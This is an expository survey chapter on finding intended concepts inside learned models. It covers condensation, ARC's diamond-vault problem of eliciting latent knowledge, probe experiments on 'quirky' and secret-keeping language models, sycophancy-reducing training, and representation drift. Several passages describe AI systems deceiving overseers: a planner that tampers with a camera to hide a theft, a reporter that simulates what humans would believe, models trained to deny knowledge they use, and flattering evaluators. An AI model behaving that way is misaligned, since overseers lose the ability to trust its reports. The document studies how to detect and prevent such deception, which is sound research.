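Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, uses an information desk to explain the idea. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerks never carry more text than the answers require. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it is better to put the equations in a notebook with both tags, because a visitor who asks about both subjects would otherwise get them twice.

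In the mathematical version, the questions are observables (Eisenstat calls them "given variables"), the notebooks are latents, and entropy measures the amount of text. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of observables, the latents fetched contain exactly as much information as the observables. For each latent, we count only the information it adds to the latents with broader tags.

Suppose $X_1$ consists of a shared bit $C$ and a private bit $N_1$, and $X_2$ consists of $C$ and another private bit $N_2$. All three bits come from fair coins. We can compare two ways of organizing them:

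| Latents and their tags | Fetched for $X_1$ | Fetched for $X_2$ | Fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ (both), $N_1$ (first), $N_2$ (second) | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| All of $X_1$ (both), $N_2$ (second) | 2 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The arrangement with $C$ as a separate latent is perfect. The other arrangement is wasteful because a clerk who needs only $X_2$ also has to fetch $N_1$. Bob used this second arrangement against Alice when he took $X_1$ as his latent.

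The two guarantees differ mainly in what they require of each agent. Wentworth and Lorell let Bob's model be as wasteful as he likes, provided that his latent mediates, and place the stricter requirements on Alice. Condensation's agreement theorem requires both agents to organize their models well, but it covers concepts at many levels, whereas a natural latent is a single variable.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates these levels with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. A good condensation has a latent for the common shape, one for the centre of each group and one for the centre of each cluster. An agent that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can describe the full set just as briefly, but it does badly when someone asks only about the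 last few.

For two perfect condensations of the same observables, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other and all the latents there with broader tags. A goal about the centre of one cluster might therefore turn into a goal about that cluster, its group and the common shape. Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is the special case in which one latent has all the tags, so no latent has broader ones. They also show how to turn a natural latent into a condensation with twice the error. A condensation yields a natural latent for any group of observables, but in general only a weak one, which an observer can recover from all but one of the observables but not necessarily from each alone.

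Condensation has some of the same limits as natural latents. The agents must still agree about the given variables, as Demski (2026) notes in *Condensation and relevance*. A perfect condensation may not exist, even approximately, and the coins and the lamp have none. The theory also measures only the effort of fetching information and ignores the effort of computing with it, though the effort of computing may well be why a real agent re-encodes a concept.

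Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, adds that his strongest results require concepts to be well separated in scale. His example is a picture of a tree and one of its branches. Looking at the branch helps to establish the shape of the tree, so the theory cannot cleanly divide the information between them unless the tree is much larger than the branch. He illustrates the conditions with sums of dice rolls and would like less artificial examples.

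When concepts are not well separated, one agent's latent may correspond to several of another's. Eisenstat considers a random walk, a path that moves up or down by one unit at each step, which two agents summarize by recording the position at different times. No record of one agent matches a single record of the other, but a few of the other's records are often enough to estimate it. An agent with a goal about the position at noon could still pursue it if its new model recorded the positions at 11:58 and 12:03, though its estimate of the noon position would sometimes be off by a few units.

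## A diamond in a vault: finding the intended concept in a learned model

The theorem about natural latents guarantees that a good enough model determines the temperature of a gas, but someone still has to find the temperature in the model. One option is to train a second system to read it out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines whether we can trust such training.

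The example is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators. People cannot operate the actuators well, so an AI does. The AI relies on a predictor, a trained model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI looks for the actions whose predicted video people would like best.

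The AI is therefore searching for a plan that produces a good video, and the diamond matters only insofar as it affects the video. If a plan loses the diamond but tampers with the camera so the picture still looks right, the AI has no reason to reject it. Ring and Orseau's agent could alter its own observations using a delusion box, but this AI can find a way to do so by ordinary search. Yet to predict correctly what a compromised camera will show, the predictor presumably has to represent what happened to the camera. Christiano and colleagues call this information the predictor's latent knowledge.

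The aim is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answered honestly, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

### Two reporters

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and label each case correctly. The designers then hope the reporter will also answer correctly when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

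To see how this could fail, suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A reporter called the direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and works out which of the human's values applies. Another, called the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude. They differ in just one kind of case:

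| What happens | Diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Present | "Present" | "Present" |
| Theft that people can see | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Theft hidden by tampering | Gone | "Gone" | "Present" |

The training data contain no hidden thefts, so both reporters fit them perfectly. If the data did include a hidden theft that deceived the labeller, the human simulator would fit them better. An AI that consulted the human simulator would once again have a reason to deceive people.

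Christiano and colleagues test training strategies with a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" looks for a possible world where that strategy produces a bad reporter. One such world, however unlikely, defeats the strategy. They limit the game to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and leave aside borderline cases such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

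### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Since both reporters answer the training questions correctly, the builder could add a penalty for some other feature of the human simulator.

One candidate is to prefer the less complex reporter. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts. But the translation may grow with the predictor while the human model stays the same size, so imitating a human could be simpler if the predictor is large enough. For example, if the predictor represents the room in terms of fields, the reporter may have to work up through atoms, molecules and solid bodies before it can count the people there.

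A penalty on computing time faces a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and the direct translator can reuse that result, whereas the human simulator has to reason from the video afresh. The breaker replies that this reasoning may not be very hard in any training case. The human simulator's computing time would then stay roughly constant, while the time needed to read the predictor could keep growing. A cleverly chosen set of hard cases might still give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

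The builder could also penalize a reporter for relying on the last stages of the predictor's computation, since the predictor works out the diamond's fate before it produces the video. But people's belief that the diamond is safe may become certain before the diamond's fate does. For example, a robber might first make sure that the camera will show the diamond whatever happens, and only later decide whether to take it. A reporter that outputs "present" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is finishes sooner than an honest one, so the penalty favors it.

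The human simulator would work with any predictor that produces videos in the same format, while the direct translator works only with a predictor that has the right variables. So the builder could penalize reporters that work with many predictors. A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsensical answers when paired with any other. If the predictor is a huge simulation of a few simple physical laws, that description may be short.

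Finally, people could compare the reporter's answers across cases. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only for that plan, people should be suspicious. But a bad reporter might learn to give answers that pass every consistency check people can apply. Like the human model, these checks need not get harder as the predictor grows.

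### Better labels

Instead of a penalty, the builder could improve the training data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and the observers check three others and find nothing wrong. The operator knows there was tampering, so a reporter that imitates the observers gets this case wrong.

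The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer who checks all hundred. This reporter agrees with every label the operator gives, but misses tampering that depends on something no human understands.

AI assistants could help the operator understand more, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work well. But the predictor learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. This method may need much less computing power to acquire some knowledge than any process that people can follow. If so, the predictor would know things that the best-informed operator didn't, even if both used a similar amount of computing power.

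The last strategy removes this gap. People search for the changes to their own world model that would let them predict the videos best, and adopt them, so they might predict as well as the predictor does. But the best model might have no variables for diamonds, robbers or rooms, and people who adopted it could predict every pixel without being able to tell whether the diamond was there.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that simulates our universe and software that turns it into pictures of us walking around. They suspect that the right match between the program and everyday objects would be obvious once somebody found it, but they have no general procedure for recognizing the right match in an arbitrary model. Their examples come from physics, but they expect real mismatches to be messier, with networks doing part of their work in ways that people wouldn't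 recognize as concepts.

A model without a variable for diamonds may still pass the carry-over test that "river" failed in French, because some complicated combination of its variables could pick out exactly the cases in which the diamond is present. The model can fail the test, though, if a theft leaves no trace in any video, now or later. Predicting the videos then doesn't require distinguishing the theft from a night without one, and no reporter could recover a fact that the predictor never represented. Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases because they aim to recover only information that the predictor has.

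In 2021, Christiano gave about an even chance that there is a solution that works in every case. He and his two coauthors were unsure whether ontology identification made up half of the remaining difficulty or a twentieth.

### What the labels carry information about

Dretske's definition shows why more easy cases don't help. Let $D$ be whether the diamond is present, $H$ whether a person watching the video would conclude that it is, and $L$ the label. In every training case all three agree, so

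$$P(D = \text{present} \mid L = \text{present}) = P(H = \text{present} \mid L = \text{present}) = 1$$

The label therefore carries information about both the diamond and how the video looks to a person. Training rewards a model equally for tracking either one. For the same reason, the history of the bacterium's magnet could not determine what the magnet was for.

We can put the same point in terms of evidence. Let $R_D$ be the hypothesis that training has produced the direct translator and $R_H$ the hypothesis that it has produced the human simulator. After we have watched the reporter answer $n$ easy cases correctly,

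$$\frac{P(R_D \mid \text{answers})}{P(R_H \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(R_D)}{P(R_H)} \times 1^n$$

Even a million correct answers don't change the odds that the reporter is the intended kind. The starting odds depend on which kind of reporter the training process tends to find, and the penalties were meant to improve those odds.

To separate the reporters, designers need cases in which $D$ and $H$ differ and the label follows $D$. In channel theory, this means adding connections of the type "looks present" that are not of the type "present", just as a flashlight with a dead battery separated "the switch is on" from "the bulb is lit". Three sources could supply them:

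1. Other sensors. A scale under the pedestal might register a theft that the camera misses, and the designers could take their labels from the scale.
2. Interventions. A trusted person could take the diamond away while leaving the picture unchanged, or spoil the picture while leaving the diamond in place.
3. Later discoveries. Somebody could open the vault after a month and correct the labels of cases that nobody could judge at the time.

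Each of these rules out a reporter that simulates a person who saw only the video, but not one that simulates a better-informed person, such as someone who has also read the scale. Extra sensors make deception harder, since a plan must now produce both a false picture and a matching false weight. Christiano and colleagues recommend them as a precaution but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might get round any number of sensors. They also think it would be dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

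Still, each new source of labels could make human simulation harder, because a bad reporter then has to imitate someone who knows more. At some point, training may find the variable for the diamond more easily than it finds such an imitation. The breaker's replies show only that training may never reach that point.

### Would success prove too much?

One argument against a fully automatic solution starts by assuming that such a method exists. The method takes correct labels for a limited set of easy cases, along with a predictor whose internal computations contain what is needed, and produces a reporter. The reporter never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

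Since that answer is sure to be right, we can add the new case to the easy set and run the method again, with a new predictor if necessary. As long as suitable predictors exist, the process can't stop until it has covered every case. We would then have turned a small, narrow set of labels into an oracle that could answer the question in any situation, including ones for which nobody has yet decided what the words should mean.

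The argument's advocates find this hard to believe, because how a concept extends to an unfamiliar situation depends on what people want the concept for. Suppose a robot surgeon could turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would all work, but it would starve because it could not digest any food on earth. A simple "yes" would be the wrong answer to "Is the dog healthy?" But a mirror-image diamond would be as good to its owner as the original. The labels recorded only plain facts about ordinary dogs and diamonds, so it is unclear how the method could have learned that mirroring matters for dogs but not for diamonds.

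One reply is that the reporter doesn't have to give a definite answer to every question. It could output "ambiguous" when the diamond has been ground to dust, and the AI could choose plans for which the answer is a clear "yes". There seem to be many situations that people cannot label even though the meaning of "the diamond is there" is perfectly clear, and these are the ones that matter in the vault.

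Another reply is that the argument assumes its strange conclusion. It supposes that for every enlarged set of cases, some predictor's computations contain a simple and safe rule for at least one more. That is implausible if the cases include some in which the meaning of the question is disputed. The expansion might stop where the clear cases end, which would not be evidence against a method that works on clear cases.

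The advocates answer that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of people's values. Someone who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would count the mirrored dog as clearly healthy. This is a good objection to relying on the reporter to recognize ambiguity in every case, but it doesn't show that narrow data are useless. The expansion is also fragile. Even with a perfect guarantee, the advocates haven't shown that the process ever reaches every case, since each round might add less than the one before. With an imperfect guarantee, errors would build up from round to round, as they did in the copied message. So a method could be useful for a few steps beyond its training data without implying an oracle.

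### From easy questions to hard ones

Experimenters usually read a network's internal state with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing a text. They often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

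In an early test, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In Bob's version of addition, for instance, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high. They combined twelve sets of questions with eight base models to make 96 of these "quirky" models.

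They then trained probes on Alice's questions only. The labels on those questions fit both "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to output", so the probes could have learned either. On Bob's questions, where the two differ, probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings. In later layers, some probes tracked the output instead.

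The hardest test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53 and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. Another technique flagged unusual internal activity without any examples of Bob's mistakes, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

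These results show that a network can represent an answer it doesn't give. But a score of 0.79 means the probe ranks a false statement above a true one about a fifth of the time, and an AI that searches for plans could exploit much rarer errors. If one plan in a thousand fools the reporter and the AI looks at 10,000 plans chosen at random, it should find about ten that do. The models had also learned about sums and capital cities from human text before anyone taught them Bob's mistakes, so their ontology wasn't exotic.

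Mallen and colleagues mention a benchmark, also from 2023, that is closer to the vault example. Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models on several proxies for an outcome, then tested whether probes and further training that used only examples with accurate proxies could predict the outcome itself.

Later results on easy-to-hard generalization are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalized reasonably well with limited supervision, and presented them as a promising approach to eliciting latent knowledge. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe distinguished safe from malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87 in a model with 70 billion parameters, but the same method scored only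 0.67 in a model with 8 billion.

### Looking for truth without labels

A reporter trained on human labels may learn to imitate humans, so we might try to do without the labels. One method looks for a direction in the network's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, as they should if the direction represents truth. But a person's opinions are also roughly consistent in this way, so the method could just as well find what someone would believe.

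In practice, these methods tend to find whatever feature is most prominent in the model. Canavan and colleagues gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Probes trained on an easy task with labels had the same problem, and combining the two approaches helped only partly.

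The methods were also little help in identifying questions that had no answer. When the researchers mixed political value judgements with the mathematics problems, the scores for the value judgements varied nearly as much as those for the mathematics. They had hoped for middling scores on the value judgements and confident scores on the mathematics. In the vault example, such a reporter could not be relied on to answer "ambiguous". Canavan and colleagues warn that nobody may notice these failures, because people would want to use such methods exactly where they have no correct labels to check against.

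*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test designed to be impossible for another label-free method. The researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, then used the method to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because the model had not learned to connect a poem's quality with the sun. If a designer's concept is just as arbitrary relative to what the model has learned, the designer has to supply labels.

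### What is true and what somebody expects

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction between the two reporters more directly in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logical truths, facts about the world and facts within fiction, such as who carried the ring to Mordor. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 in two harder settings. In one, a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers counted a true statement as the lie.

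With that scoring, a probe for literal truth should score close to 0, and a probe for what the user expects should score close to 1. A score near 0.55 suggests that the probes had learned some mixture of features that happened to agree on ordinary statements, rather than cleanly learning either of ARC's reporters.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the settings together, it did well on all of them. So the networks contained a direction that worked in every setting, but training on narrow data had not found it. This result supports collecting examples in which the truth differs from what is expected, but it is less reassuring about kinds of deception that nobody has thought to include.

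They also pushed a model's activations along the directions they had found. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The general direction may therefore be a summary that is convenient for an observer but that the network doesn't use. It might be good enough for checking a plan, but designers would have less reason to treat it as the network's own concept of truth.

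### Whether the answer is hidden at all

A reporter needs access to the predictor's internals only if the predictor's knowledge isn't available from outside. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model gave advice suited to a female user but, when asked, said it had no information about the user's gender. Another language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. Reading the trained model's internals improved the auditor's guesses, but the most effective techniques needed only the trained model's inputs and outputs.

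Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an even simpler explanation for one apparent case of hidden knowledge. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model answered "yes" every time, though only half of the conclusions were valid. Yet a probe trained on arguments with other structures separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

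Most of this knowledge was already in the model's output scores. Before it answers, the model computes a score for "yes" and a score for "no". The "yes" score minus the "no" score was usually larger for valid conclusions, and this difference by itself gave an AUROC of 0.89. But the difference was always positive, so the model always answered "yes". Changing one number, the threshold for answering "yes", raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model about thirteen times as large, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared.

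Villuri and colleagues also tried a task in which an ant follows directions on a grid and the model judges whether the ant ends up at a stated position. On long paths, the probe scored 0.58 and the model's outputs scored 0.54, so the model had hardly any knowledge to find. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe scored 0.70 and the outputs scored 0.59. This comparison is a useful check before concluding that a model is concealing something. But a low score from a simple probe is weaker evidence of ignorance than it may seem, because a concept may be present in a form the probe cannot detect, as it would be in ARC's case of mismatched ontologies.

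### Telling the model how reliable its labels are

Another approach changes what training rewards and leaves the model's internals alone. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), the prompt in each training example describes how reliable the model's evaluator is. In their test, a user proposes an answer to an addition problem and the model says whether it is right. If the answer is wrong, the model earns a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of $s$ for agreeing anyway, where $s$ measures how suggestible the evaluator is. During training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so whether honesty or flattery earned more reward depended on the evaluator.

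The researchers then told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a value outside the training range. The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. The average covers nine training runs. The model learned to use the descriptions in six of them and stayed about as sycophantic as before in the other three. In a test on political writing, the method raised the even-handedness score of a model trained on slanted articles from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the same model scored 82% without any of this training.

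The hope for the vault is that a model could learn how weak and careful evaluators differ, then work out what an evaluator who cannot be fooled would approve. In the addition test, the researchers could reward honesty because they knew the right sums. But the vault's designers know the right answers only for thefts they can detect, so the model might take "an evaluator who cannot be fooled" to mean a person who watches the video very carefully.

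## Features that move inside a neural network: representation drift

Suppose the vault's designers have trained an honest reporter that reads certain numbers inside the predictor, and the predictor keeps learning. A month later, the predictor may contain just as much information about the diamond but store it in different numbers, which would turn the reporter's answers into nonsense. This is representation drift, a change in how a learner encodes something while the thing encoded stays the same.

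We can treat the activations of one layer as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If we average the points for pictures that contain diamonds, and then the points for pictures that don't, the arrow from the second average to the first is a direction that encodes "diamond". A linear probe gives a point $x$ the score

$$w\cdot x + b$$

where training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The score depends only on how far $x$ lies in the direction of $w$. As Tsatsos notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), movement at right angles to $w$ leaves it unchanged.

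### A reading that falls by half

Take a layer with only two numbers. A picture with an amount $d$ of diamond and an amount $g$ of glitter has the activation $(d, g)$, and the agent's goal is to make the reading along $w = (1, 0)$ as high as possible. That reading is $d$. Further training then rotates the encoding by 60 degrees:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}\cos 60^\circ & -\sin 60^\circ\\ \sin 60^\circ & \cos 60^\circ\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.87\\ 0.87 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

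One unit of diamond is now represented by $(0.5, 0.87)$, so the goal's value falls from 1 to 0.5, although nothing in the world has changed.

Halving every reading would do little harm by itself unless the goal had a threshold or competed with other goals, because the agent would still prefer more diamond to less. The reading's new dependence on glitter is more dangerous. One unit of glitter is now at $(-0.87, 0.5)$, so the reading has become $0.5d - 0.87g$ and the agent has a reason to avoid glitter. If the encoding had rotated the other way, the reading would be $0.5d + 0.87g$, and the agent would prefer glitter to diamonds.

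Small updates can add up to such a change without anybody noticing. A rotation of 5 degrees lowers the reading by only 0.4%, but twelve such rotations make 60 degrees.

To repair the goal, the designers can use anchors, examples that they run through the network both before and after the change. If anchor $i$ had the activation $x_i$ and now has $y_i$, the method of least squares picks the rotation that minimizes $\sum_i |y_i - Rx_i|^2$. A rotation doesn't alter lengths, so this is the same as maximizing $\sum_i y_i \cdot Rx_i$. In two dimensions, the best angle satisfies

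$$\tan\theta = \frac{\sum_i (x_{i1}y_{i2} - x_{i2}y_{i1})}{\sum_i x_i\cdot y_i}$$

with the signs of the top and bottom fixing the quadrant. Suppose one anchor has moved from $(1,0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$ and another from $(0,2)$ to $(-1.7, 1.1)$, both with a little noise. The fraction is $4.2/2.8 = 1.5$, which gives an angle of about 56 degrees. The repaired goal reads along $(0.55, 0.83)$. A unit of diamond then scores 0.998, and a unit of glitter lowers the score by only about 0.06.

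The choice of anchors matters because they determine the map only for the directions they cover. If the only anchor were a picture of pure glitter, a reflection would fit it as well as a rotation does, and the reflected goal would be to avoid diamonds. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so there are many more directions to cover.

An anchor is what channel theory calls a connection: it joins one old activation to one new one, as a flashlight joins a bulb to a switch. The old type "the reading along $w$ is above 0.8" translates to "the reading along $Rw$ is above 0.8". If the rotation $R$ is correct, the old counterpart of a new activation $y$ is $R^{-1}y$. Since $w\cdot(R^{-1}y) = (Rw)\cdot y$, $y$ has the translated type exactly when its old counterpart had the old type. A correct rotation therefore gives an infomorphism, and the goal translates exactly.

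These connections only relate the new network's activations to the old network's, though, and the designers wanted the reading to track diamonds. Suppose glassmakers have since learned to make fakes that produce the same pictures as real diamonds. The old network would have given those pictures a high reading, and the realigned network does too. Realignment has restored the encoding perfectly, but the encoded property no longer tracks diamonds. More anchors of the same sort would not reveal this, because they only compare the network with its earlier version.

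### Probes after further training

Tsatsos measured how far a direction rotates in real language models and what effect the rotation has. The study used four base models, trained mainly to predict text, and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a "distilled" model trained on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger reasoning model. Tsatsos used 450 prompts to train a probe on each base model to detect harmful requests, then applied the probe unchanged to that model's successors. The safe prompts also contained alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process.

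The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC, which was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed by no more than 0.03. If the rotation had been the only source of loss and the two classes had formed equal round clouds, a probe would have kept a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, as in the two-dimensional example. For the distilled models that fraction is 0.82 to 0.86, but the probes kept 0.88 to 0.98, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to their weights.

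AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, and a goal may also need a threshold. On a second set of prompts, the ranking again changed little between the base models and the distilled ones. But at the default threshold, the probes in the base models flagged 29% to 42% of requests that only sounded harmful, and the probes in the distilled models flagged 38% to 68% of the same requests. Even in the base models, the probes were partly detecting the appearance of harm, and no realignment would correct that.

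Some probes also keep working through long stretches of a model's pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests probes that predict a model's benchmark performance. One probe, trained at step 400,000, still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. In another model, the AUROC of a different kind of probe, which learned small adjustments to the model's weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 as those weights changed.

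Further training can also change how the network uses an encoding without changing the encoding itself. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their chat versions whether people or AI systems had written various German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't, and often ranked them in reverse. The extra training that turns a base model into a chat model made the answers worse on average. In a second test, on true and false statements with negations, several base models represented the truth almost perfectly but didn't use it in their answers, and the same kind of training repaired the answers.

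Laubrock exchanged internal states between versions of a model to locate the change in the authorship answers. From the middle layers on, the change was in the positions after the text, where the model processes the question. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a model's training. The model's answers about newspapers and textbooks improved, but its answers about chat messages came out reversed. Similarly, an agent might keep an accurate encoding of diamonds while a few thousand examples changed whether it sought or avoided them, and a probe of the encoding would not reveal the change.

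### Carrying directions with anchors

Designers can sometimes use anchors without estimating a rotation. Rotating two activations together doesn't change their dot product, since $(Rx)\cdot(Ra) = x\cdot a$. So if we describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of anchors, the description is the same before and after the encoding rotates. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) credits this idea, called relative representations, to Moschella and colleagues in 2022. It also cites model stitching, a technique from 2014 in which researchers join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another and see whether the hybrid still works.

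Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tried relative descriptions on five families of language models whose layers differ in size, using 300 prompts as anchors. They compared ten directions, including ones for refusal and sentiment. In anchor coordinates, the directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Probes trained on other models' anchor coordinates distinguished positive from negative examples in these four families with an average AUROC of 0.95.

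Gemma, the fifth family, had an average similarity of only 0.19 to the others, and some of its directions pointed the opposite way. Probes from the other families scored 0.56 on Gemma for scientific reasoning and 0.61 for sentiment, not far above chance. Someone who had tested anchors on the first four families and then used them to transfer a goal to Gemma could have reversed the goal.

A probe transferred to a new model can fail even when the new model contains the information the probe needs. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes transferred from a small model to a larger one worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on programming code and on identifying languages. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features restored full performance.

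Researchers can also steer a model by adding directions to its activations, but these directions transfer less completely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning. In a closely related model, these vectors typically gave part of the improvement that that model's own vectors gave, from 28% to 74% in several of the pairs tested.

### Dictionaries of features

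Researchers often look for many features at once with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It computes a list $z$ of mostly zero strengths from the activation $h$, and rebuilds it as

$$\hat h = \sum_i z_i e_i + b$$

where $e_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. It would be convenient to write a goal in terms of one feature, say number 4,012, if that one is active whenever a text is about diamonds.

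But the dictionary depends on the random seed used to start its training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same layer of a language model with different seeds, and only 30% of the features were shared. Smaller dictionaries vary less between seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match across seeds in a dictionary of 512 features, but only 54.5% did in a dictionary of 32,768.

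Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in their random seeds. They counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of activations, while the unstable ones tended to respond to rare surface details such as fragments of words.

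Even the unstable features were reproducible as a group, because those from different runs spanned much the same region of the space. For example, one dictionary may describe a plane with axes at 0 and 90 degrees, while another describes the same plane with axes at 45 and 135. These differences between dictionaries aren't drift, because the network itself never changed. They are a reason to tie a goal to a direction or a region in the network rather than to a dictionary entry.

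Fine-tuning, further training for a particular use, produces a different pattern. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied dictionaries from base models to the matching chat models and found that the dictionaries rebuilt activations only 7% to 8% worse. But on the words where the two models' activations differed most, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. For one small model, they listed the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the base and chat versions, and the two lists had only five features in common. The directions had largely stayed the same, but the inputs that activated them had changed. A goal attached to one of those directions would need no realignment, but it could still end up being about something else.

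A common way to track such changes is to keep the dictionary fixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines a feature's drift as its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start. In the two-dimensional example, if every picture contains one unit of diamond and no glitter, the drift is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. It would be the same if the encoding had not changed and half of the diamonds had disappeared from the pictures.

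A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features from several models at once, which makes it possible to separate the features they share from those specific to one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to versions of a model saved during pretraining, from 1 billion to 286 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Some features began as detectors for particular words and became detectors for whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this continued even after the model's accuracy had levelled off. That looks more like a change of concept than a change of encoding. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a crosscoder showed that training for reasoning put shared features to new uses and suppressed some that only the base model had. A designer therefore still has to check whether a shared feature is about the same thing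 in both models.

### Whether networks converge

Drift would be less worrying if all capable networks ended up with the same encoding. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. Natural latents would be one explanation. The main evidence came from pictures paired with captions. For each pair, the researchers found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those pictures and captions belonged to the same pairs. The overlap grew as the language models got better. Rotating a network's encoding doesn't affect this measure, because rotation preserves distances.

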